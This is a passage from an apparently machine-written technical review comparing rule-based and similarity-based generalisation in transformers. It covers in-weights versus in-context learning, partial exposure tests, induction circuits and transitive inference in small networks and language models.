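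If every example had equal weight, BX would get −s from AX and +s from BW, and the result would be a tie. Fitting the weights breaks the tie. AW resembles BW but has the opposite label, so BW needs a larger weight to counteract it. AX needs a smaller weight, because AW already pushes its total in the right direction. For s = 0.4, solving the equations gives weights of about −1.47 for AW, −0.41 for AX and +1.59 for BW. The total for BX is then

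0.4 × (1.59 − 0.41) = 0.47.

In general, Lippl and Stachenfeld find that the total for BX is

2s² / (1 − 2s²).

This equals 1 when s = 0.5, meaning the model is as confident about BX as about the training examples. That happens when the model represents the two features entirely separately. As the model represents particular combinations more strongly, s falls and so does the total, which is only 0.09 at s = 0.2. But the total stays above zero, so a model that always outputs the more likely label will output 2 every time, even when 2 is only slightly more likely.

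This may explain the contrast between weights and context. Training the weights repeatedly corrects errors, which can break the tie, while a network that has only learned to match a query to its context may only compare the two. *From Frege to chatGPT* makes the broader point that the learning process inside a trained network can have different properties from the process that trained it. However, nobody has shown that this happened in Chan and colleagues' networks, and a transformer could also learn to correct errors while it reads the context.

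The calculation also suggests why noise matters when comparing the studies. A slight preference for label 2 gives perfect accuracy if all BX stimuli are nearly identical, but not if they vary enough for some to cross the boundary. In Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment with points on a plane, the centres of neighbouring clusters were six standard deviations apart. Chan and colleagues used centroids made of 32 numbers. If those numbers range from about −1 to 1, as their illustration suggests, two centroids would typically be about 15 standard deviations apart. The same weak preference could therefore look fully rule-based in Chan and colleagues' study but partly exemplar-based in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment.

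Chan and colleagues also used a different scoring method, counting the labels that their networks gave to BX, without a zero-shot baseline. Their design avoided the unequal difficulty of the features in the film reviews and face photographs.

Another possible explanation is the scale of the initial weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes two ways networks can learn. In "lazy" learning, the network's internal features hardly change, and it behaves much like a kernel model. In "rich" learning, which small initial weights encourage, it develops new features suited to the task. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports an experiment in which networks learned to classify points, with one region left out of the training data. Only the rich networks generalised to the missing region. If Chan and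 colleagues' transformers learned richly and the earlier feedforward networks did not, that could explain some of the difference.

Depth and architecture seem less promising explanations. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that adding layers to a network with random weights makes it represent whole combinations more strongly, which weakens the rule-based answer. They also trained vision transformers, which process images, to add the numbers represented by two pictures. On new pairs, the models gave sums that were too close to zero, as their theory predicts when a model partly memorises combinations. Convolutional networks, an older type of image-recognition network, made the same kind of error. So a transformer that learns in its weights can still depend partly on memorised combinations.

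A direct comparison would require training a feedforward network on Chan and colleagues' 64-number stimuli and scoring it the same way. They report no such experiment.

### Replications and related results

There appears to be no published replication of these experiments. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives some indirect support to the weights result. The task is to predict the next value of each cell in a grid, which depends on whether an odd or even number of cells in its neighbourhood are on. The training data leave out one pattern, chosen so that predicting from similar patterns must give the wrong answer. A two-layer transformer still reached up to 100% accuracy on the missing pattern, which shows that information in the weights can support more than prediction by similarity. But the rule depends on every cell in the neighbourhood, so it is the opposite of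 a rule that uses as few features as possible.

The closest follow-up is *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (Ootani, 2026). Ootani trained transformers with about 6,000 to 10,000 parameters to answer questions about two objects, one on the left and one on the right. Training left out one type of question, such as the shape of the object on the right, but included questions about that object's colour and the other object's shape. The input always contained the answer, either as a description or as a list of numbers. By the end of training, the transformers did no better than chance on the missing type of question.

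Ootani regards this as support for Chan and colleagues' context result, though not as an independent finding. It could equally count against the weights result, because the network failed to generalise what it had learned in its weights about answering each type of question, even though the objects were in the context. The task is also harder than partial exposure, because the network has to combine two parts of the question and can't succeed by ignoring one.

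Ootani's work also shows that a technical setting can distort such comparisons. The first version of the paper said that shared parameters caused a difference between two ways of supplying the objects. Ootani withdrew that explanation after finding that the difference came from the initial scale of the numbers added to every token. The difference fell from 5.7 percentage points to about zero when the information had its own position in the sequence. Chan and colleagues' results could depend on similar choices, so a replication would need to vary the scale of the initial weights as well as the training data.

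## Language models follow rules in the prompt more as they grow

The small transformers that split their answers evenly in the context experiment had never processed language. Chan and colleagues also gave the partial exposure test to language models, using words for colours and shapes instead of lists of numbers. The largest model, from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper *Training compute-optimal large language models*, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on text from the web.

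### One prompt, step by step

One prompt contains three facts: a red triangle is "hib", a blue square is "fep", and a red square is "hib". Each fact appears six times, in shuffled order, which makes 18 examples. The prompt ends with "a blue triangle is", and the model supplies the next word.

Colour alone explains these labels, since the red things are hib and the blue things are fep. A model that follows the colour rule labels the blue triangle "fep". Overall similarity gives no clear answer, because the blue triangle shares its colour with the blue square and its shape with the red triangle.

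The shape version changes only the red square's label, which becomes fep. Squares are now fep and triangles are hib, so the rule-based answer for the blue triangle becomes "hib". The cue-conflict control leaves out the red square, so colour and shape predict the labels equally well. All the prompts differ only in the red square, so a model whose answers change between them must be using that example.

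Chan and colleagues tried four phrasings: "red circle", "a circle that is red", "an object that is circular and red" and "an object that is red and circular". Word order might matter if a model gives more weight to the word closest to the label. The pattern of results was similar for all four phrasings, and they report the average across them.

### Why the score needs a control

Unlike the small transformers, a language model may already be biased towards one of the two features. In the control, the 70-billion-parameter model followed colour more often than shape, the opposite of the human shape bias. Chan and colleagues suggest that this may be because speakers often mention an object's colour even when the listener doesn't need it.

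Without a control, this preference could be mistaken for a colour rule. Rule-basedness is therefore how often the model follows a feature when that feature is predictive, minus how often it follows the same feature in the control.

As an invented example, suppose a model follows colour 60% of the time in the control, follows shape 30% of the time and gives some other word 10% of the time. If it follows colour 75% of the time when colour is predictive, its rule-basedness for colour is 0.15. If it follows shape 40% of the time when shape is predictive, its rule-basedness for shape is 0.10, even though it may still follow colour more often than shape.

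A strong preference for one feature limits a model's score for that feature. A model that follows colour 90% of the time in the control can score at most 0.1 for colour, but up to 0.9 for shape. If a model uses only the two labels in the prompt, the average of its two scores can't exceed 0.5, whatever its preference. The average is therefore a fairer way to compare models.

The language model sometimes answered with a word that was not one of the labels, and did so more often when the prompt had not already labelled the object. Chan and colleagues compare this to mutual exclusivity, the assumption that a new thing has a new name. These answers complicate the rule-basedness score. If the red square only makes the model less likely to answer with a non-label word, both labels can become more common, and the score rises even though the model is not using a rule. If the model is using the rule,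 it should also give the competing label less often.

### What changed with size

The 70-billion-parameter model followed the predictive feature, whether colour or shape, more often than it did in the control. Chan and colleagues call this behaviour partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion was effectively exemplar-based, like the small transformers.

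In the paper's example prompts for partial exposure, one label appears twelve times and the other six, and the rule-based answer is always the rarer label. In the control, both labels are equally common. This imbalance affects how to interpret the results. The prompts for the small transformers corrected for it by repeating the rarer label's example, but these example prompts don't.

A model that favours the more common label would therefore score below zero. A learner that adds up similarities would too, because the red square adds a little to the competing label's total. The largest model's positive score is thus stronger evidence of rule-following than it first appears. The smallest model's result is harder to interpret, because a slight tendency to follow the rule could cancel out a slight preference for the common label. Larger models may also be less sensitive to how often a label appears,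 which could explain some of the trend.

Chan and colleagues tested these models only on information in the prompt, so it remains unknown whether the 70-billion-parameter model generalises differently when it uses information stored in its weights.

The evidence for the size trend comes from three models from 2022. No one appears to have published results of the partial exposure test on language models from 2025 or 2026, although the test needs only short prompts. In July 2026, Ootani still cited the 2022 paper for the difference between weights and context.

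### The explanation from language

Chan and colleagues hypothesise that language contains many sparse rules, that training on such data teaches a transformer to look for rules in its context, and that only large models pick up this structure. The evidence differs for each part of this hypothesis.

Language contains some sparse rules. The choice between "a" and "an", for example, depends only on the first sound of the next word. But *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that such cases are not typical. It describes language as a great many constructions that are sensitive to similarity, frequency and context, with rule-like constructions as a limiting case. Speakers also depart from general rules in thousands of idioms and conventional word combinations. This weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it, since a huge body of text could still contain enough sparse rules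 to influence training.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people can generalise from grammatical form alone. They consistently used the relation between active and passive sentences to extend a new verb, even when they associated no meaning with it. Language models generalised very differently, so training on language doesn't necessarily lead a model to use this relation as people do.

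Small transformers learned to follow a rule after training on partial exposure sequences, which directly supports the second premise. Those sequences all required the same kind of answer, whereas ordinary text mixes rules with exceptions and other material.

The third premise has the least support. It mostly restates the trend among the three language models, and adding layers or attention heads to the small transformers did not make them more rule-based. A direct test would be to train language models of several sizes on text with more or fewer rule-like patterns, then compare how rule-based they are.

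### Other explanations for the size trend

Larger models may simply make better use of what is in the prompt. A score of zero means that adding the red square did not make the model follow the predictive feature more often. This could happen because the model compares the blue triangle with similar examples, or because it can't keep track of 18 shuffled facts. Asking each model to label the objects it has already seen would help separate these possibilities. Chan and colleagues evidently asked about such objects, because they compare how often the model invented words for seen and unseen ones, but they don't report its accuracy on the seen ones.

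Research from the following year makes this explanation plausible. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested whether models would follow labels that contradicted what they had learned in training. In one task, the prompt labelled positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". The researchers scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would score 0%.

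Small models barely changed their answers when the researchers reversed the labels in the prompt. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the larger models, fell from 90.3% accuracy with normal labels to 22.5% with all labels reversed. When the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. These experiments show that small models of that period relied less on the labels in their prompts than large models did. They don't show whether the models used rules or similarity to the examples, because either strategy would lead a model to adopt the new labels.

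Wei and colleagues also gave models points described by 16 numbers and asked whether a new point lay above or below an unstated threshold. The largest Codex model beat random guessing by 19%, while smaller ones beat it by no more than 9%. Larger models were therefore better at learning from examples even in a task that generally requires combining many features, where a rule about a single feature wouldn't work.

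Finetuning also affects how well models follow the labels in a prompt. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, which is finetuning on tasks phrased as instructions. The tuned models were better at learning "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels. Even with every label reversed, their accuracy did not fall below chance, while an untuned PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes finetuning with arbitrary symbols as labels. Models of every size tested became better at following reversed labels after this finetuning, although it included none. A new test of rule-basedness would therefore need to compare models before and after finetuning, as well as models of different sizes.

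Another explanation is that language models have already learned from text to treat colour and shape as separate features. In English they are usually different words, and text contains many combinations of the two. The small transformers received both features in a single token and had no earlier training on text. Lippl and Stachenfeld calculated that representing features separately strengthens the rule-based answer, so a larger model might do better because it separates colour from shape more cleanly. Repeating the test with invented features, or with features that usually occur together, could show how much this matters.

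The apparent effect of size could also come from the amount of training. Chan and colleagues don't report how much text the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models learned from. If the larger models had more training text, the comparison can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more parameters. The PaLM models are a better comparison because they had the same training data and procedure, but Wei and colleagues did not give them the partial exposure test.

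### Coloured animals and the order of examples

In *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) tested whether language models can combine two simple rules. The prompt pairs coloured animals with positions on a grid. Colour determines the horizontal position and the animal determines the vertical one, or the other way round. The prompt gives the positions of nine of the 25 combinations of five colours and five animals, and the model has to work out the other 16.

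Suppose the examples cover every blue animal and alligators of every colour, and the question is about a red elephant. The blue elephant gives the vertical position and the red alligator gives the horizontal one, so copying the position of either would get only half the answer right. Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both did well on these new combinations, which means they were doing more than copying the most similar example.

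The models did much worse when Russin and colleagues rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates. The examples still determine the answer, because changing blue to red moves the position by the same amount for an alligator as for an elephant. The drop therefore suggests that the models found it easier to use rules in which each coordinate depends on one feature. This is closer to Chan and colleagues' definition of a rule than high accuracy alone would be, but the complete answer still depends on both features, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model will ignore an irrelevant one. Two models are also too few to establish a trend with size.

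Both models also did better when the prompt grouped related examples than when it mixed them. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (2025), by the same researchers, relates this to an earlier experiment with people. In that experiment, grouping improved learning by 0.47 standard deviations when the categories followed a simple rule, while mixing improved it by 0.33 when no simple rule was available. Chan and colleagues shuffled all their examples, so their conditions may have been relatively unfavourable to rule-following.

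Russin and colleagues also trained small transformers, and their results seem to reverse Chan and colleagues' finding. A transformer that learned the animal task in its weights failed on new combinations, while one that had practised learning similar tasks from context succeeded. But the second transformer had practised on tasks with simple rules and grouped examples, which encouraged that behaviour. The first transformer also generalised well from its weights on an easier task, sorting items into two categories. It failed when it had to combine two coordinates after training on nine examples, which is a different problem from ignoring an irrelevant feature.

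### Rules that models can state

Other researchers use "rule" for any logical or mathematical condition, however many features it involves. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people and language models on the number game, in which a player sees one or more numbers and judges which others belong to the same group. Given 16, a player might think of powers of two or of numbers close to 16. People switched flexibly between rules and similarity, while the models relied more on mathematical rules. People could also generalise from a single example, but the models needed more. These results support the view that language models can favour rules in context, but a mathematical rule about one number is different from choosing which of two features matters.

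In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models a task that people had done in a 2016 study. The models had to learn which objects an invented adjective, "wudsy", applied to. The objects came in three sizes, three colours and three shapes. The researchers showed each model about 75 objects in small sets, adding the correct labels to the prompt after each set. Of the 112 rules they tested, 34 depended only on the object itself, such as "blue or small". The other 78 required comparing it with the rest of the set, such as "same colour as another object".

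The table shows the share of correct answers for the last quarter of the objects.

| Learner | Rules about the object itself | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.812 | 0.754 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 0.969 | 0.784 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.892 | 0.758 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.916 | 0.740 |
| GPT-4 | 0.987 | 0.737 |
| People | 0.932 | 0.792 |

Accuracy rose with size in Gemma but showed no clear trend in Llama 2. The larger Llama 2 model did slightly better on the first kind of rule and slightly worse on the second. Loo and colleagues could run each model only once on each list, so they did not test these differences for statistical significance.

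High accuracy on the first kind of rule is also weak evidence that a model found a rule. Size, colour and shape have only 27 possible combinations, and by the last quarter the prompt contained about 56 labelled objects. If all combinations were equally likely, around nine-tenths of the remaining objects would be repeats. A learner that copied the labels of exact matches and guessed the rest would get about 95% right, which is close to the best scores. Repeats help less with the second kind of rule, because the same object can have a different label in a different set. Models and people were both less accurate on this second kind.

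Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state a rule before classifying the next objects. The stated rule matched its classifications 96.3% of the time for the first kind of rule, but its final statement was equivalent to the true rule in only 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for a statistical model that searched through combinations of logical operators. GPT-4 tended to list many features. For example, when the true rule was "blue or green", it gave green objects plus blue triangles and blue rectangles, leaving out blue circles. Such a description is a logical rule, but it isn't rule-based in Chan and colleagues' sense because it uses more features than necessary.

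After finetuning on human answers, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's responses to new lists of objects, a better fit than the statistical model's. Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, may extend their rules to accommodate new examples instead of always looking for the shortest rule.

### Predicting numbers from examples

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) stud、ies how models predict a continuous quantity. The researchers gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 input-output pairs from an unknown function, then asked for the output at a new input. The models' errors were well below those expected from copying the output of the nearest example. The researchers conclude that the models do more than retrieve earlier examples.

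Doing better than copying is an easier test than it looks. In these settings, the functions vary around zero with a variance of 0.001, and the added noise has the same variance. Even if the new input exactly matched an earlier one, copying that example's output would give an average squared error of 0.002, because both outputs contain noise. Always guessing zero would give the same error, with 0.001 from the function and 0.001 from the noise. A model can therefore do better than copying by averaging several examples, without finding a rule.

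The models' errors were often close to those of Gaussian process regression, the similarity-based method that Dasgupta and colleagues used as a reference for exemplar-based generalisation. Success at this task is therefore not evidence for sparse rules. The models' predictions also fitted Gaussian processes with short lengthscales, which are more exemplar-based, better than those with long ones.

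Here too, the 14-billion-parameter model made smaller errors than the 8-billion-parameter one, but the 32-billion-parameter model was not significantly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Larger models can thus be better at learning from a prompt even on a task where relying on similarity works well, so an improvement with size isn't enough to show that they rely more on rules.

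## How matching in context differs from ordered structure in weights

The results so far come from models' answers, which don't show how a network reached them. Other researchers have examined the internal workings of small transformers or analysed mathematically what attention can compute. Their work suggests why transformers often generalise by similarity to examples in the prompt, and why training on the same facts can produce a more ordered structure in the weights.

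### Attention as a vote among examples

When the values that an attention head averages are labels, the average is a vote among the examples. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, write the output of a simplified transformer this way. Apart from a term for the query itself, which has no label yet, their formula is

answer = Σ yⱼ exp(scoreⱼ) / Σ exp(scoreⱼ),

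where yⱼ is the label of example j and scoreⱼ measures how well that example matches the query. This way of turning scores into positive weights that add up to one has the name softmax. With two labels, the total weight on examples with label 2 can serve as the probability of answering 2.

Under a simple assumption, this vote is identical to the generalised context model, the exemplar theory from psychology. Suppose each score is b times the number of features that an example shares with the query. If there are n features, an example that differs on m of them has n − m matches, so its weight is

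exp(b(n − m)) = exp(bn) × exp(−b)^m.

The factor exp(bn) is the same for every example, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the total. This leaves s^m, with s = exp(−b), which is the similarity that Nosofsky's formula gives to an example with m mismatches.

Take b = 2 and the partial exposure test, where AW and AX have label 1, BW has label 2, and the query is BX. AX and BW each share one feature with the query and get a weight of e² ≈ 7.39. AW shares none and gets a weight of 1. The probability of label 2 is therefore

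7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 1) ≈ 0.468.

The exemplar formula gives the same number, since s = e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and 1/(2 + s) ≈ 0.468.

As b grows, attention becomes sharper and the probability approaches one half. When BW is repeated, as in Chan and colleagues' test, the probability approaches two thirds, so a single vote of this kind can't explain why their networks split their answers evenly.

Training could also give colour a large b and shape a b of zero, as in exemplar models with selective attention. But those settings are fixed in the weights for every prompt, and each score depends only on the query and one example. A single layer therefore can't determine from the examples which feature to ignore. Earlier layers have to compare the examples with each other and change what the later layer matches on. An exemplar-like answer takes fewer steps, which may be why it was the default after Chan and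 colleagues' few-shot training.

### The induction circuit

In most prompts an item and its label are separate tokens, so a head that matched the query to an earlier copy of the same item would attend to the item, not the label. Transformers solve this problem with an induction circuit, which uses attention heads in two layers. For example, a prompt might contain "dovel yes, jug no" and end with "dovel".

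1. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the position before it and copies what it finds. The token "yes" now also carries the information that "dovel" preceded it.
2. In the second layer, a head compares the final "dovel" with what the earlier tokens now carry. The token "yes" is the best match.
3. This head copies "yes" to the final position, and the network predicts it as the next token.

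Researchers call the first-layer head a previous-token head and the second-layer head an induction head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes the operation as match-and-copy. It also notes that in large language models these heads emerge at about the same time as a marked change in the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced the circuit to three numbers, which control how strongly each label attends to the item before it, how strongly the query attends to a label that carries a matching item, and how strongly the retrieved label affects the output. The researchers proved that training a simplified two-layer transformer on item-label pairs can change only 19 independent quantities, however large the model is. In their experiments,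 only the three above grew large. When they trained only those three, the circuit emerged in much the same way, slightly sooner.

The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that the items point in random directions. Random items hardly resemble each other, so the experiments did not involve partial matches. But the calculation extends easily to stimuli like Chan and colleagues', which join two lists of numbers. The query's match with an example is a sum of products, so each half that matches adds to the total. The circuit then computes the vote described above, with the strength of its second-layer matching corresponding to b. The mechanism that copies a label after an exact match therefore also uses overall similarity when no exact match exists.

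Training can produce circuits other than induction circuits. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi et al. trained models that had to infer the task from the examples before they could answer a query. Several different circuits emerged in successive phases, whereas an induction circuit emerges in a single phase.

### What the proofs about similarity establish

Nearest-neighbour prediction, which gives a query the label of the single closest example, is the extreme case of the similarity vote. Li and colleagues studied a single attention layer, in theory and in simulations, trained on randomly labelled examples spread evenly over a sphere. The correct answer was always the label of the nearest example. They proved that with suitable starting weights, training reduces the error to zero, even though it could in principle get stuck. The trained layer also behaves like a nearest-neighbour predictor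 on new kinds of data, as long as the points stay on the sphere and no example with a different label is nearly as close as the nearest one.

That last condition excludes the partial exposure test from the guarantee, because AX and BW are equally close to BX and have different labels. A more basic limit is that the layer was trained on answers that followed nearest-neighbour prediction. The proof therefore shows that attention can learn this strategy, but not that it would learn it in preference to a rule that fits the data equally well.

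Kernel regression is a softer version of the same idea, in which every example contributes and closer ones count for more. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, showed how to set the weights of a five-layer transformer so that it computes

prediction = Σ yⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/h²) / Σ exp(−dⱼ²/h²)

exactly, where dⱼ is the distance from the query to example j and h determines how quickly an example's influence fades. The construction needs more attention heads as the prompt gets longer. It proves that such a transformer exists, but not that training finds it.

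Shen and colleagues tested what training does find by training small transformers on 50,000 smooth functions on a sphere and comparing the attention in the last layer with the exponential weights in the formula. The average correlation was 0.86 with four examples in the prompt, 0.75 with eight, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with 32. The highest figure is the least reliable, because two unrelated lists of four numbers often correlate strongly by chance. With 32 examples the resemblance is fairly clear but far from exact. Nearby points on a smooth function have similar values, so weighting examples by similarity was a good strategy for this task.

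The evidence from a trained language model is much weaker. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-2 five sentences, took the attention scores of one head in its last layer, and sorted them from highest to lowest. The resulting curves looked somewhat like a kernel's. But any scores sorted this way fall from left to right, so the resemblance hardly distinguishes kernel regression from other uses of attention.

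"Kernel" also refers to two different methods here. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models correct their errors on the training examples, which breaks the tie between AX and BW. Kernel regression, as Shen and colleagues use the term, only counts votes, so the tie remains. A similar difference helps explain what happens when a transformer learns an order.

### Seven ranked items

If Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cal, then Ann is older than Cal. Psychologists call this transitive inference and have tested it in people and many other animals. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to compare in-weights and in-context learning. Stephanie Chan, the first author of the 2022 study, is a co-author.

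The items were seven images of handwritten characters with a hidden ranking from A, the highest, to G. Each token contained two images side by side, and the network had to predict whether the left one ranked higher. Training used only neighbours in the ranking, such as A and B or D and E, while the test used pairs further apart. The transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each, and no other layers except the final output.

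For in-weights learning, the ranking stayed fixed throughout training and the context contained unrelated pairs with random labels. For in-context learning, every sequence had new images and a new ranking. The context contained all six neighbouring pairs in both orders, making 12 labelled examples, and the query repeated one of them. A third network was first trained on linear regression, then given the same in-context test. Each regression context contained 12 inputs with their outputs from an unknown linear function, and the network had to predict the output for another input.

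| | In weights | In context | In context after linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 14,000 | 40,000 | 50,000, none of them on rankings |
| Transitive inference | Yes | Only on pairs that include A or G | Yes |
| Better on more distant pairs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of variance in the two main directions | 41% and 11% | 73% and 4% | 72% and 9.3% |

The last row comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a network's internal vectors vary most. After in-weights learning, the main direction arranged the pairs by how far apart their items ranked and by which one came first. After in-context training on rankings, the main direction explained more of the variance but mostly separated the pairs that had occurred in the context. Neither of the two directions distinguished F and D from D and F. After training on linear regression, the main direction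 again arranged pairs by distance. The arrangement of pairs along the main direction therefore indicates an ordering, but the share of variance it explains does not.

Geerts and colleagues repeated the main tests on ten networks per condition and found the same pattern. The in-context network also failed on distant pairs in the middle of the ranking when they used a full transformer with its usual additional layers.

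### How the in-context network found its answers

The in-context network's error dropped suddenly after about 12,000 training steps, as an induction circuit formed. Geerts and colleagues measured each second-layer head's induction strength, which is the query's attention to the correct token in the context minus its average attention to the incorrect ones. Induction strength rose sharply in all of these heads when the error dropped.

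They then switched off heads one at a time by setting their output to zero. Only one head had a large effect, and its induction strength was low (it is head 4 in the paper's text, but head 0 in a figure caption). Next they switched off all the second-layer heads except that one and one other. Accuracy was higher when the other head had greater induction strength. This suggests that several heads can do the matching and replace each other, while the low-strength head passes on something they all depend on, though it remains unclear what.

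A similarity vote would produce the in-context results without any knowledge of the ranking. If the left and right items of a pair are its two features, the query BD shares a feature with four of the context pairs. BC and CD have the label "higher", while BA and ED have the label "lower". These votes cancel, and so do those of the other eight pairs, so each label has a probability of exactly one half. The same is true of any other two items from the middle of the ranking that are not neighbours.

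End items are different because their labels never conflict. A is always the higher item, so the query AC matches AB and BC, which vote "higher", and only DC votes "lower". With b = 2, the vote for the right answer is 60%. It rises to 76% for AG, and is also 76% for BC because that query has an exact match in the context. Geerts and colleagues also note that success on end items doesn't require transitive inference, since a network can learn that an item with only one neighbour is at an end.

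### Why training can recover the order

In-weights learning can go further than this vote because it corrects its errors. Suppose a network gives each item a score, starting from zero, and answers "higher" when the left item has the larger score. The first correction raises A and lowers G. B does not move, because its comparisons with A and C pull it equally in opposite directions. At the next correction, the network already has AB partly right but has made no progress on BC, so BC pulls B up more than AB pulls it down. B's score is now between A's and C's. With further corrections, the order spreads inwards from both ends.

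Once the scores follow the ranking, the network can compare any two items. It performs better on distant pairs because their scores are very different, so noise is less likely to reverse the answer. Geerts and colleagues give a closely related explanation, based on earlier theoretical work. A consistent set of ranks is the solution with the smallest weights, whereas memorising each pair would require larger ones.

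The same reasoning suggests why linear regression helps. Von Oswald and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on in-context linear regression learn to imitate gradient descent, the usual method of correcting weights, while they process the prompt. A network that does this can correct errors without changing its own weights. Geerts and colleagues found that their regression-trained network had no induction circuit and spread its attention over many positions. However, two ordinary correction steps, one for each layer, would still leave C, D and E tied. If the network also orders these three, it must do something more efficient.

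The network failed on distant pairs after the standard in-context training, but it learned to answer them when Geerts and colleagues added such pairs to the training queries, though it was no better on more distant ones. The original training had rewarded copying, since the context always contained the query with its answer. These results, like those from Chan and colleagues' few-shot training, do not show that in-context learning inevitably works by matching.

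Matching is not a mistake in this task either, because the neighbouring pairs don't show that the relation is transitive. Some relations aren't: rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. Geerts and colleagues therefore present the task as a test of inductive bias, not capability.

### The same contrast with a different kind of generalisation

Transitive inference is not rule-based generalisation in Chan and colleagues' sense. A network following a sparse rule ignores some features, whereas a network comparing B with E needs both items. The trained network also does not seem to chain together statements such as "B is higher than C" and "C is higher than D". Chaining takes more steps for distant pairs, so it should make them harder, but the network did better on them.

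The two kinds of generalisation could still have a common source. Suppose a network learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up. In the partial exposure test, AW and AX have the same label, so W and X must contribute the same amount. Replacing A with B changes the label when the second feature is W, so it must also do so when the second feature is X, which gives BX label 2, the rule-based answer. In the ranking task, adding the left item's contribution to the right item's gives the order. An in-weights preference for such sums would explain both in-weights results, and a vote among the examples would explain both in-context results. This account fits the behaviour, but researchers haven't tested it inside Chan and colleagues' networks.

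Geerts and colleagues also looked for the same contrast in large language models, including versions of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Gemma 3. Each prompt compared 20 items in pairs, then asked about two of them. The models had to answer yes or no without writing out their reasoning. They did better when the order matched real sizes (such as whale, dolphin, goldfish) than when it contradicted them. But a model that has learned that whales are larger than goldfish doesn't need to infer anything from the pairs, so this result is weak evidence that information in the weights leads to transitive inference.

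The researchers then asked the models to imagine the items on a number line or on a circle. Every model except the smallest Gemma answered better with the number line, and the advantage was largest when the order contradicted or scrambled real sizes. They take this as evidence that a linear arrangement helps in-context inference. Part of the difference could come from the circle prompt, because being told to imagine a size order on a circle may be confusing.

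### A line inside the weights

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, studied how an order forms in the weights by training one-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs from rankings of 10, 15 or 20 items. Each item was its own token, so the network had to learn a vector for it from scratch. The networks learned the neighbouring pairs almost at once. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, while the items' vectors moved towards a line. For 15 items, positions along this line correlated at 0.96 with the true ranks.

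Singh explains the line with an argument about the smallest vectors that do the job. Let sᵢ be the position of item i along the direction that the network uses for its answer, and suppose training requires neighbouring items to be at least γ apart. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours short vectors. Any part of a vector that points in another direction adds length without affecting an answer, so the shortest solution has all the items on one line. Any gap wider than γ adds length too. The N items, numbered from 0, therefore end up equally spaced around zero:

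sᵢ = γ (i − (N − 1)/2).

Two items k ranks apart then differ by kγ, so the network orders every distant pair correctly and its confidence grows with distance.

In the trained networks, however, the gaps were wider near the ends. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each, but the proof already covers that case and gives equal spacing. A better explanation is that weight decay in practice trades vector length against confidence in the answers. If seven items sit at the whole numbers from −3 to 3, widening the last gap moves only the item at 3, while widening the gap between 0 and 1 moves the items at 1, 2 and 3, whose distances from the centre add up to 6. Extra confidence therefore adds less vector length at the ends, which could also help to explain why networks do better on pairs that include an end item.

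With further training, accuracy on distant pairs fell again and the line became less distinct, which the argument about short vectors doesn't explain. Singh's reported measurements come from the point in training when each network's accuracy on distant pairs was highest. Networks without weight decay never formed a line. Geerts and colleagues' network succeeded with almost no weight decay, but its inputs were image features from another trained network rather than vectors learned from scratch. How readily in-weights learning finds an order may depend on details such as the amount of weight decay and the type of input.

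Singh also examined Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model. One direction in its internal vectors for the digits 0 to 9 correlated with their order at about 0.81. For the months, the correlation was 0.41. Singh attributes the weaker result to the months forming a cycle, but with only 12 months a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Text from the web also contains many comparisons between distant numbers, so the model need not have inferred the order from comparisons between neighbouring ones. Singh notes that these correlations don't show that the model uses the directions to answer questions.

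### Finding a path through a memorised graph

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports a sharper contrast between context and weights on path-star graphs, which are made up of several separate paths that start from one central point. The model gets the end point of one path and must give the route to it from the centre. The first step is the hardest because the model must choose a path before it has followed any of them.

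Earlier researchers designed this task so that models that learn by predicting the next token would fail. Such models fail even on small graphs when the prompt lists the connections, but succeed even on massive graphs when they have memorised the connections in their weights. This contrast appears in both transformers and Mamba, a different type of sequence model, so attention alone doesn't explain it.

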